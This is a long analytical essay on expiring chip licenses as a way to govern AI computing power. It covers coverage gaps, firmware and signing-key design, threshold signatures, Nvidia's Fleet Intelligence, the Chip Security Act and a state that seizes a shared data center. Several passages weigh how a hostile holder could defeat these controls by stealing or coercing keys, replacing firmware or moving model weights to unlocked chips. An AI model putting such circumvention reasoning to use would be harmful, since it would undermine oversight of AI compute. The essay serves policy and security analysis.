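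If Petrie is right that this limit was harder to build than a license check, a well-made license check might last longer. But a software company and its competitors broke the mining limit without a state's laboratories. Nvidia could also respond by putting revised versions of the limit on new cards, which the outside parties cannot do for chips the host has already seized.

Microsoft's Xbox One game console lasted far longer. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful attack after more than 12 years. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes it as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses. The attack works only on the original model, and Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the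 Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as too complex for widespread use.

The Xbox One shows that a company can build a lock for mass-produced hardware that resists public attack for over a decade. But it is an unusually favorable example. TechSpot calls it a remarkable exception among consoles and notes that hackers broke its predecessor, the Xbox 360, years earlier. The people working on it were private researchers, and it took 12 years for one of them to announce a break. A government that had found one earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret. The stakes were also lower than for a site with 100,000 AI chips, which might decide a contest between states.

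In both cases the count starts when customers could first buy the hardware. The host may also start preparing when the chips go on sale, long before it seizes the site. If a lock takes 15 months to break and the host has already studied the same model for a year by day 0, it needs three more months.

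## Chips that have no license check

Even if the host cannot defeat the license check, it could keep computing by running its models on chips that never had one. A model's weights are a file, which the host can copy to any suitable chips before or after day 0. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the file takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

How much this helps depends on coverage, the share of useful AI computing power that comes from chips with a license check. The estimates of the host's reserve assumed 100 percent coverage, meaning that every chip at the site had the check and the host had no other chips.

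### One chip in ten

Suppose instead that 10,000 of the site's 100,000 chips come from an early batch without the check. The other 90,000 halt within nine days. The early batch keeps running, and at 40 percent utilization it does:

10,000 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day

These chips pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days. After 81 days they have done as much work as the other 90,000 chips did in their last nine days. The host has these 10,000 chips on day 0 without having to modify them, whereas in the earlier example, with 50 workstations and eight hours of work per chip, it needed 67 days, plus preparation, to free its first 10,000.

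| Coverage at the site | Chips without a check | Time to match GPT-4's training | Copies of a model they can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1,000 | 19 months | 10,000 |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 58 days | 100,000 |
| 50 percent | 50,000 | 12 days | 500,000 |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of a million copies for the whole site.

Whether 90 percent coverage is enough depends on what the outside parties fear. If the largest training runs three years after GPT-4 used at least 64 times as much computing power as GPT-4 did, the remaining 10,000 chips would need more than ten years to complete one. Coverage of 90 percent would therefore still make it very hard to train a new frontier model. It would hardly restrain a host from using a model it already had, since 100,000 copies could run for as long as the hardware lasted. Even at 99 percent, the host keeps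 10,000 copies, as many as it would under a fallback to 1 percent of full speed.

Coverage refers to computing power, so counting chips can mislead. An A100 does roughly a third as much work as an H100, so if the 10,000 chips were A100s, coverage would be nearly 97 percent. If they were a newer model, faster than the H100, coverage would be below 90 percent.

The host can also use chips outside the shared site. If it owns 20,000 H100s without a license check in another city, it still has twice the computing power of the one-in-ten case, even if every chip at the shared site has a check. It might also rent chips abroad. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a company can use computing power in another country without importing any components. American rules meant to close that route for restricted users took effect on November 19, 2026.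 Coverage should therefore be measured as the share of chips with a license check among all those the host could own, rent, seize or build.

Encrypting the weights so that only chips with a license check could read them would make copying harder. But the host may have trained the model itself and kept an unencrypted copy. If it has no such copy, it might need to break into only one chip to extract the weights.

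### How long new hardware takes

The strongest license checks are built into a chip's circuits, so nobody can add them to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs might take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips, they also estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Together, changing the designs and displacing the older chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer actively starts work. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

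The second part of that estimate depends on rapid growth. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a check, chips with checks would provide 50 percent of that power after one year, 75 percent after two and 94 percent after four, even if nobody scrapped an old chip. Petrie and Aarne note that old chips would take longer to displace if growth slowed.

In that example, the old chips without a license check still provide as much computing power in year four as in year zero, although their share of the total has fallen to 6 percent. The falling share protects the outside parties if their aim is to keep the host from overtaking them. But if they want to prevent anyone from running a particular dangerous model, the absolute amount matters more, and it shrinks only as old chips fail or their owners hand them over.

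Ansari cites a similar estimate from Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so the two are not independent.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. No independently tested license lock existed at the end of 2026, so many of those data centers will probably open with chips that lack one.

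### Firmware updates and retrofits

A firmware update could reach existing chips much sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust license check would take about six months once the manufacturer cooperates. It would be hard to do without the manufacturer, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne add that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, so the signature need not always come from the chip's main designer. For example, a maker of network components might be able to add some controls to its own part.

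The owner also has to install the update, and rollback protection does not force them to. At the shared site, attestation would show which connected chips still ran the old firmware, and the agreement could exclude those chips until the host updated them. A chip in a warehouse would keep its old firmware. An updated chip would still have only its existing physical security, which Petrie and Aarne consider limited.

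A retrofit adds a separate device to hardware already in use. The device might go into a spare expansion slot in the server or replace a part such as the network card, through which the chips exchange data with other servers. A retrofit needs less help from the chip designer and might suit countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips. A device that only takes measurements cannot stop the chips from running. A replacement network card could interrupt a large training run by blocking traffic between servers, but the chips inside one server could probably still run a smaller model.

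Owners would have to shut down their servers and let installers in. With eight chips per server, the site in the running case has 12,500 servers. If each took a technician two hours and 50 technicians worked eight-hour shifts, installation would take about two months. After day 0, the host might be able to remove the devices just as quickly. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a retrofitted part is easier to separate from the chip than an integrated one, and suggest a protective enclosure that installers could also retrofit. A retrofit also adds a delivery that somebody could tamper with, so the parts would need guarding on their way to the site.

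Software on the server's main processor is the easiest option for outsiders to build, because it doesn't need the chip designer's signature. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing such software to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. The chips' owner can replace the software, though, so it is better for providing evidence than for controlling how the chips are used. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with a firmware license that signers renew only after auditors have received evidence of permitted use.

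Owners will also care about the price. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the cost can rise by at most 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require the system and 20 percent if it has high-level support. If the site's chips cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, those limits are $30 million to $60 million, $150 million and $600 million. A state that wanted a credible agreement could afford any of these amounts.

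### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on four levels. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a functional prototype or a production system. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a mechanism that there is no clear way to build.

The mechanisms that Ansari rates as currently deployable collect information, such as cloud companies' billing records and coarse measurements of a data center's power consumption. Identity checks on cloud customers are rated near-term, while on-chip metering, which an expiring license needs to count down, still requires R&D. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch, because the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature.

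The ratings are based on the most advanced public evidence, so they would not reflect a secret prototype. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Even so, governments and companies have so far adopted the kinds of measures rated near the top of the scale.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia's stated purpose is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers will use the software to show American export officials which chips they have and where the chips are.

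Fleet Intelligence consists of an open-source program on the customer's servers and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid, the program collects data in read-only form and sends it to the service. With only read access, the program cannot halt a chip.

Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it includes cryptographic attestation, which proves the hardware's identity and configuration, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The 100,000 H100s in the running case are Hopper chips, so the software would provide their operating data without that proof.

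Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, but it doesn't check licenses on any of them. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia doesn't give the total number of chips concerned, so outsiders can't calculate the percentage covered.

Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' premises after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, which would hurt a growing cloud company but would not disable the chips it already had.

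### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a legal requirement with much the same purpose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). In June its lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4 that the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to include the act in the final defense package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and Congress still had to pass it.

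A company can comply with the bill without changing a chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines a "chip security mechanism" to include periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic declarations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and location checks through a landmark server. The secretary of commerce may accept other methods that show a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. In the bill, "attestation" can therefore mean a company's declaration, with no signature from a chip.

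None of these methods stops a chip. The June text says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. An expiring license would presumably count as such a mechanism. The clause doesn't forbid these mechanisms, but it makes the bill a poor legal basis for demanding them. The text also doesn't direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

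Even the duty to report problems became weaker between March and June. The committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), called for a final rule that "includes" a requirement to tell the government when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" this requirement. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the later negotiations, but confirming which wording survived requires the final text.

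The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also predicts that the government would deny more export licenses, which are permissions to ship goods and are unrelated to the signed messages that let a chip run.

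Under the June text, the secretary would have a year after enactment to impose the basic requirements. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due within two years, and the secretary would then have up to two more years to require them. Rehman objects to the delay, and also to merely "periodic" inspections, since owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare.

As part of that assessment, the secretary would have to estimate what it costs to circumvent each mechanism at scale and examine methods for preventing unauthorized use. For a license check, the cost estimate would require the hours of work per chip and the success rates, which nobody has published. That estimate would be the act's most valuable contribution to the running case, even though the act would not put a license lock on any of the 100,000 chips.

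### Whether the technology is feasible

Chip companies opposed the bill partly on technical grounds. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

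Foster's account is one side's recollection of a private conversation. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to impose software on its customers if it thought the software could not work. But Neuffer objected to mandatory on-chip mechanisms, and Fleet Intelligence runs on the server, so the announcement does not completely refute him. The whole dispute is also about locating chips, so neither Foster's account nor the announcement shows that Nvidia could build a license check that could withstand a hostile holder.

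Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with verification before a chip could connect. That would restrain a disconnected host only if the chip itself made the check, because a host that stays offline can avoid a check made by the network.

Intel On Demand, a feature-licensing program that Intel is now discontinuing, is the nearest commercial precedent for licenses that a processor checks itself. Intel had to build the licensing system into the processors before selling them, and it applied only to those models. Processors still did their ordinary work without a license, so the program was never a test of licenses that the whole chip needs to run. Customers who disliked the arrangement could buy from AMD, and AI chips that require a license would face the same competition.

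### Makers outside the agreement

Besides Nvidia, AMD sells AI accelerators, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei makes them in China. Each company controls its own designs and signs its own firmware, so Nvidia's cooperation would not add a license check to the others' chips. To reach high coverage, an agreement needs a check from every maker whose chips the host could obtain in quantity.

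A host with a domestic chip industry could replace the locked chips instead of breaking the locks. Suppose, hypothetically, that its factories make 5,000 accelerators a month, each half as fast as an H100. After a year the host has 60,000 of them, equivalent to 30,000 H100s, or 30 percent of the seized site's computing capacity. So even a lock that survives for years may not deprive the host of computing power for that long.

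Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies and countries dominate advanced chip manufacturing. That window is narrowing and may close in about the time needed to develop and deploy the controls. The outside parties could try to keep it open by restricting the supply of chipmaking equipment. The Match Act, which Eastland reports is in the same defense package, would further restrict what toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML can sell to China. If the act slowed China's production of accelerators, it would improve coverage by limiting the number of chips without a license check.

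Competition can also weaken the rules for American chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act requires the secretary of commerce to assess foreign chips' competitiveness every year. The secretary could waive the act's requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security interests, and that export controls could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The waiver reasonably protects an industry that would otherwise lose sales to unregulated rivals. But if lawmakers attached the same waiver to a license requirement, the share of chips with a license check could fall as foreign chips without one spread, and fall again as American manufacturers won permission to omit it.

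## Who signs the renewals

A license check moves the decision about whether the chips should run from the holder to the signers. The host in the running case still pays for electricity and staff, but it can compute only while the signers agree. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme acknowledge that their licensing scheme takes authorization away from the company that deploys an AI agent and gives outsiders a way to halt the agent. They add that the company may have no commercial reason to adopt the scheme.

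Licensing can spread power over chips or concentrate it, depending on who would control them otherwise. It divides power when three rivals sign for a site that one of them would have controlled alone, but concentrates it when one ministry signs for the chips of 1,000 companies that would each have decided for themselves. Adding signers does little to spread power unless they are independent, because three offices that obey the same president amount to one signer.

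### Requiring several signatures

In a threshold signature scheme, *n* parties can sign, and a license is valid once any *k* of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne describe a simple version for firmware updates. The chip checks each signature against a list of approved signers, ignores repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures.

In another version, each party holds a share of one private key, and they jointly compute a single ordinary signature without ever assembling the whole key in one place. The chip then needs only one public key. With 1,000 security blocks on each chip, this would cut the weekly delivery of licenses to the site from about 20 gigabytes to about 6. But the finished signature usually looks the same whichever parties made it, so it doesn't show who approved the license.

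If each renewal needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. With three parties, one refusal is enough if all three must sign, but two are needed if any two can sign. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a host to keep running, but it also makes it easier for one party to stop an honest site.

In the running case, the host is a signer and will always sign for its own site, so only the other two signatures restrain it. Both outside parties refuse after day 0, and the site stops under either rule. The rules give different results if the host offers one outside party, say, a third of the computing power in return for its signature. Under two-of-three, that deal is enough to keep the site running indefinitely.

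The table also compares the risks to the keys. It assumes that each party has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its key and a 1 percent chance per year that the host steals it, and that these events are independent.

| | All three must sign | Any two can sign |
|---|---|---|
| The host seizes the site | Either outside party can stop it | Both outside parties must refuse |
| One outside party refuses over an unrelated dispute | The site stops | The site keeps running |
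| One party loses its key for good | The site stops for good | The site keeps running if the other two both sign |
| Yearly chance that lost keys make renewal impossible | 3 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Yearly chance that the host steals enough keys | 0.01 percent | 2 percent |

Three-of-three looks better for a site that one of the signers might seize, and the parties can largely remove its weakness to lost keys. Each party could split its key into five shares, kept in separate places, and sign with any three of them. If each share has a 1 percent chance of loss in a year, the chance that any of the three parties loses the ability to sign falls from 3 percent to about 0.003 percent. All three parties would still have to approve each renewal, so any of them could stop the site over an unrelated political dispute, such as one about fishing rights.

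### When the holder's government controls the signers

Suppose instead that a company runs the site and a regulator in the same country is the only signer. If the company breaks the rules, the regulator stops renewing the licenses. But if the government takes over the site, it can order the regulator to keep signing renewals, and the chips will run for as long as the hardware lasts. The government needs no reserve and has no reason to attack the license check.

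Adding the defense ministry and the national science academy as signers would add no protection if both followed the same order. A legally independent regulator is better, provided its independence would survive a national emergency. The location of the keys matters too. If an outside party kept its signing equipment in the host's capital, the host could seize it on day 0 along with the chips.

Petrie argues that chip manufacturers probably shouldn't decide on licenses, because they have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. He would let them distribute licenses that a regulator has approved.

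Aarne and Petrie also consider the danger that a government might use its licensing power against users it dislikes. They suggest that chips could accept a license from any one of several major states, so that all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This would protect a company in a dispute with its own government. But it would not stop one of those states from running the chips at a site it had seized, because that state could sign its own renewals.

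### The firmware key

A holder might instead change which signatures count. In Petrie's firmware design, the license signers' public key is part of the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it from alteration. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can therefore release firmware that accepts the host's signature alone or has no license check.

Secure boot and rollback protection would both accept this firmware version, because its signature is genuine and its version number is higher. The host could install it on every chip even with all outside cables cut. Requiring three signatures on a license therefore achieves little if one signature is enough to replace the firmware.

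The host might order a manufacturer on its territory to provide that signature. Petrie also mentions that the key could be stolen, or that an employee could create altered firmware or add a hidden weakness. If the manufacturer is in another party's country, the host worries instead that a routine update might secretly make that party the only signer, so it would want to examine every update before installing it.

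Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign the firmware as well. Updates to the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller one. Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change who approves later updates. This is risky because a majority that met the threshold once could permanently lower it. In the running case, any change to the list of signers should need all three signatures, even if ordinary updates need fewer.

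Petrie's embedded design avoids this problem, because no firmware update can change its hardwired public keys. But nobody can replace a lost or stolen signing key without also replacing the chips that have the matching public key.

### Approval by several governments

The work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mainly covers how to approve rules, which apply to every device. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, a small set of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each new firmware version. Each version expires, and a majority of the approvers can extend it if they can't all agree on a replacement.

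Unanimity prevents the others from writing rules against one member, such as a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that member's country. It also means that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Without the provision for extensions, a single approver could cause a deadlock, let everyone's firmware expire and demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if that approver had secretly freed its own chips, because only the others' chips would stop. Letting a majority grant extensions prevents one state from doing this, but with three approvers, any two can still refuse together and make demands of the third.

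In a seizure, however, the same provision helps the host. If the current rules already allow what it wants to do, it needs only one ally to extend them, and perhaps none. The *flex HEGs memo* describes firmware that the approvers renew with periodic broadcasts. If the two outside parties extended the firmware for their own data centers, someone could carry the same renewal file into the seized site. The firmware's rules would still bind the host, and might forbid a large training run. To stop the site altogether, the parties would also need to license each device individually.

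An approver could also cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly helping to extend the old ones for some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would expose this on chips that still report. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and cannot approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to later research.

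A larger group could replace unanimity with voting. If approval takes seven of ten votes, a state needs four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie give this number as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number required. That would be three here, but the other states would then still have the seven votes they need. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, and suggest that smaller states could share one by acting together as a single approver.

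### One set of signatures for every chip

In his January 5, 2025 blog post *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a license that signers could not withhold from one holder without withholding it from every holder. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation.

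The signatures would not name a device, so they would work on every chip or on none. Buterin adds that the chips could require cryptographic proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. He wants it to be possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare for much more capable AI.

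The all-or-nothing rule is meant to prevent favoritism. Buterin expects that a pause relying on law alone would soon exempt armies and their contractors. If some limit is necessary, he would rather limit everyone equally than have one country dominate the rest. A signer in his scheme can't punish only one company or one small country, because refusing to sign would stop the signer's friends as well.

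This makes the scheme a poor defense against a seizure. In the running case, the host could cut every cable and still receive each week's signatures by satellite, on a memory stick or over the telephone. Three 64-byte signatures come to 384 hexadecimal characters, which someone could read aloud in a few minutes. A proof of publication would make the message longer, but a courier could still carry it.

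To stop the host, the three bodies would have to stop signing for the whole world. Suppose the scheme covers the equivalent of 10 million H100s, so the seized site is 1 percent of the total. The bodies would then stop 99 chips elsewhere for every one at the site. They might do that if they feared losing control of an AI system, but probably not to punish a seizure, and the host would know this. If the host had freed even some of its chips from the check, a worldwide halt would improve its position.

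Buterin's short description also leaves open how a chip would recognize an old signature. If each signature carried a date, the chip would need a trustworthy clock. If chips only checked that they used the signatures in order, and each signature allowed a week of running, a chip left in a warehouse for a year could later run for a year on the 52 signatures published in the meantime, which nobody could then withhold.

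A license could also cover a group of chips, rather than a single chip or all of them. Petrie suggests separate signing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a stolen key. If the chips at the shared site were their own batch, the signers could publish one weekly signature for it and stop after a seizure. But licensing chips in groups again lets the signers choose whom to stop, which Buterin's scheme is designed to prevent.

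### Stolen, lost and coerced keys

All these schemes depend on the signers keeping control of their own keys. If a holder stole enough of them, Petrie notes, it could issue itself unlimited valid licenses and would not need to attack the chips. If someone destroyed all the keys, every chip that depended on them would stop working permanently.

He recommends protecting the key from theft with a quorum of independent signers, strict physical access controls and hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that sign messages without revealing the key inside. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places in case the key is destroyed. The two aims conflict somewhat, because every backup is another thing to steal. If five copies each had a 0.2 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one being stolen would be about 1 percent, though the thief would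 still have to decrypt it. Dividing the key into shares is safer, because a single stolen share is useless.

Separate keys for each batch help only if the signers store them separately, because a thief who broke into one vault could steal every key in it.

The parties may be unable to recover from the theft of a key once the site is offline. If the keys are hardwired, the chips will keep accepting the stolen one forever. In the firmware design, an update could replace the key at an honest site, but a host that had seized the site and stolen the key would not install the update.

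Petrie's list doesn't cover coercion. A host could threaten a signer, bribe the officials who operate the signer's equipment, or detain the signer's citizens until it signs. A hardware security module offers little protection against this, because it works normally when an official uses it under threat.

How much the host gains by coercing the signers depends on the type of license. In the firmware design, the signers can write licenses in advance, and a server producing 1,000 signatures a second could sign five years of weekly licenses for the whole site in a little over seven hours. The outside parties could therefore lose five years of control in one day. If each license needs a fresh nonce and the chips limit their stored allowance, a day of coercion lets the host run the chips for only about a week, and it has to repeat the threat every week. The outside parties could also program their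 modules to sign only one license per chip per week, which would work as long as the host could not force someone to change the setting.

Under a three-of-three rule, all three parties must sign, so the host would have to coerce both outside parties. If each of them divided its key among offices in different cities, the host would need several officials to cooperate, any of whom might raise the alarm. This protects well against kidnapping or bribery but does little against a threat to the whole country, such as a blockade, because the government itself may then order its officials to sign.

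### Nvidia's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in controls would help hackers and hostile actors. It calls hardwired kill switches single points of failure that would damage trust in American technology, and notes that the company's processors are also in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to get the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the built-in government access undermined users' confidence.

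Nvidia has a commercial interest in customers' trust, but much of this is right. A license adds a way for an honest site to fail. If all three parties must sign each renewal, someone who disables one party's signing system for longer than the allowance lasts will stop 100,000 chips without touching any of them. Thousands of security blocks on each chip don't reduce this risk, because they all depend on the same signers.

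The objection is strongest against a secret switch that one party can operate remotely. An expiring license has no stop command for a hacker to send, and if a quorum must sign each license, one stolen key isn't enough to forge one. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for outsiders to examine. They would also separate the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering from the processor that receives messages, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialized AI chips, so it wouldn't apply to hospital scanners or personal devices.

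Chip licenses share the Clipper Chip's danger of storing powerful keys in a few places, but the parallel is only partial. The Clipper Chip's stored keys gave access to private messages, whereas a license signer's key permits computing and reveals nothing about the work. Dividing the keys among rivals reduces the danger but makes it more likely that a dispute will interrupt renewals. On balance, Nvidia's argument is a good reason to keep these licenses off ordinary equipment, but it is less persuasive for a site that three rival states would not otherwise agree to share.

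### Sovereignty and suspicion

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies that its chips contain any, but a buyer who can't inspect a design has to trust the seller. A mandatory license would give foreign buyers a stronger reason for suspicion, since the chips would openly contain a mechanism that can stop them from working.

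The best available way to address the fear of a hidden switch is to audit the design and examine a sample of finished chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting each device with three supervising processors from different manufacturers. The processors would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by a two-to-one vote. A weakness planted by one manufacturer would then not be enough to take over the device, although Petrie and Aarne note that a single compromised processor might still sabotage it.

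Even a perfect inspection would not remove the dependence on foreign signers. A country might run its hospitals' and banks' services on imported chips, and two governments could then shut those services down by declining to sign. Aarne and Petrie offer such countries a collective vote and perhaps a guaranteed minimum of computing that nobody could revoke, such as small clusters of chips or models already confirmed as safe. The collective vote is weak protection for any one country, because the rest of the bloc can outvote it. The guaranteed minimum is worth more, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the guaranteed minimum without the users' cooperation.

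Aarne and Petrie concede that a global system for controlling computing power could lead to serious abuse. They finally reply that governments are unlikely to build one unless they come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons. Governments that saw it that way would impose some form of control anyway, they argue, and shared control would be better than control imposed by a single power. That is a reasonable answer to a country that already faces American export controls, but a country that faces none and doubts the danger would be giving up control over its own chips for a benefit it doesn't believe in. It will probably want a veto over any refusal to renew its licenses, and with that veto it could also seize its chips and keep using them.

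## Whether expiring licenses only delay a determined holder

After day 0, both outside parties in the running case refuse to sign, and the chips halt once the host's reserve runs out. The host still has 100,000 chips, a power supply and engineers who no longer need to hide their work. A skeptic could argue that the licenses have merely postponed the day when the host gets what it wants:

1. The outside parties can refuse renewals, but the chips stay with the host.
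2. Given enough time, skill and spare chips, the host can remove the license check from any chip.
3. Nobody interrupts the host while it works.
4. Therefore, the license only delays the host.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true, but it does not establish how long the delay lasts. A three-day delay would be worth much less to the outside parties than a ten-year delay.

### Who has the chips

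The host keeps the chips because the parties put the whole site on its territory. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern computing power, but he proposes a lock because economic pressures and strategic interests often put chips in places with little oversight.

The parties could have divided the chips equally among three sites, one in each party's territory. The host would then have seized about 33,000 chips, and the other two parties would have kept twice as many between them. But each party would have had a site to seize, and a training run spread over three distant sites is harder to coordinate than one at a single site. Putting the whole site in a neutral country would only have changed who could seize it.

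Ansari, citing Lennart Heim and other researchers on computing power, gives three reasons for governing AI through chips: outsiders can detect large installations, restrict who gets advanced chips, and measure computing by the number of operations. Restricting access usually means refusing to deliver the chips, which doesn't work once the host has them. An expiring license lets outsiders keep restricting access after delivery, as long as the host can't bypass the license check.

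### Removing the check from enough chips

The host needs enough working chips, at an acceptable cost, while they are still useful. Being able to remove any check "given enough time" may therefore not help it. The claim that the host can do so is almost impossible to refute, because no engineer can prove that a chip will resist every future method of removing the check.

Suppose the chips will be useful for three years after day 0 and the host frees them at a steady rate. If the last chip is free after 22 months, one of the earlier estimates, the average chip loses 11 months of use. The host still gets about 70 percent of the work that the site could have done in those three years. If half the attempts ruin the chip, the host gets about 35 percent. At the slowest rate considered earlier, 38 years for the whole site, the host frees only 8 percent of the chips in three years, many of them late,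 so it gets about 4 percent of the work.

An alteration also has to cost less than the value of the work left in the chip. If a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over 36 months, each month of use is worth about $830. A $4,000 alteration is worthwhile only if the chip has at least five months left, so the host should stop altering chips after about 31 months. An $84,000 alteration is never worthwhile for a $30,000 chip. A host that cannot buy chips anywhere would value them more highly and keep altering them for longer.

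The skeptic's claim that expiring licenses only delay a determined holder is therefore plausible for a single chip but much less certain for a whole site. It would be true of the whole site if the host found a firmware flaw it could exploit on every chip at once.

### How long the halt lasts

The host's engineers can work on removing the check while the chips use up the reserve. Let *T* be the number of days from the seizure until the host has freed the chips it needs, and let *r* be the number of days for which its reserve can run the site at full speed. The length of the halt is:

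halt = *T* − *r*, or zero if *r* is at least as large as *T*

With a reserve of seven days, a removal time of three days means that the chips never halt. A removal time of 60 days gives a halt of 53 days, and 22 months, or about 667 days, gives a halt of 660. A host that has stored licenses does better:

| Removal time | Halt with a 7-day reserve | Halt with a 28-day reserve | Halt with a 120-day reserve |
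|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | None | None |
| 60 days | 53 days | 32 days | None |
| 22 months | 660 days | 639 days | 547 days |

If the same lock took 60 days to remove, it could stop the site for almost two months or not at all, depending on how many licenses the host had saved. Limiting the number of saved licenses matters much less if removal takes years, and makes no difference if it takes three days.

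The formula is for chips that all come back at once. If the host has a working method on day 0 and frees 150 chips a day, it has freed about 1,000 by the time the seven-day reserve runs out, so the site never stops completely. Over the 22 months, the average chip is idle for nearly 11 months, about half the halt in the table.

The host can also choose when day 0 comes. A patient host would develop its method in secret, test it on chips bought elsewhere, and seize the site only when it was ready. If the method worked over the site's own network, *T* would be a few hours, however many years the research had taken. This is the strongest argument that the delay is worth nothing, because the outside parties would get no halt.

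Even then, the license would have delayed the seizure. Suppose the host wanted to seize the site in January but first needed 18 months of secret research. It would have to wait until July of the following year. Until then, the site would operate under the agreed rules, and the outside parties might discover the research. The skeptic overlooks this part of the delay by counting only from day 0.

### A host that needs only a few days

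How long the host would take to remove the license check doesn't matter if it can finish its work within the reserve. Suppose the three parties have approved a training run that takes the whole site 50 days, and the host seizes the site on day 45. The host needs five more days, and the reserve lasts seven, so it can finish the model and copy it to chips that never had a license check.

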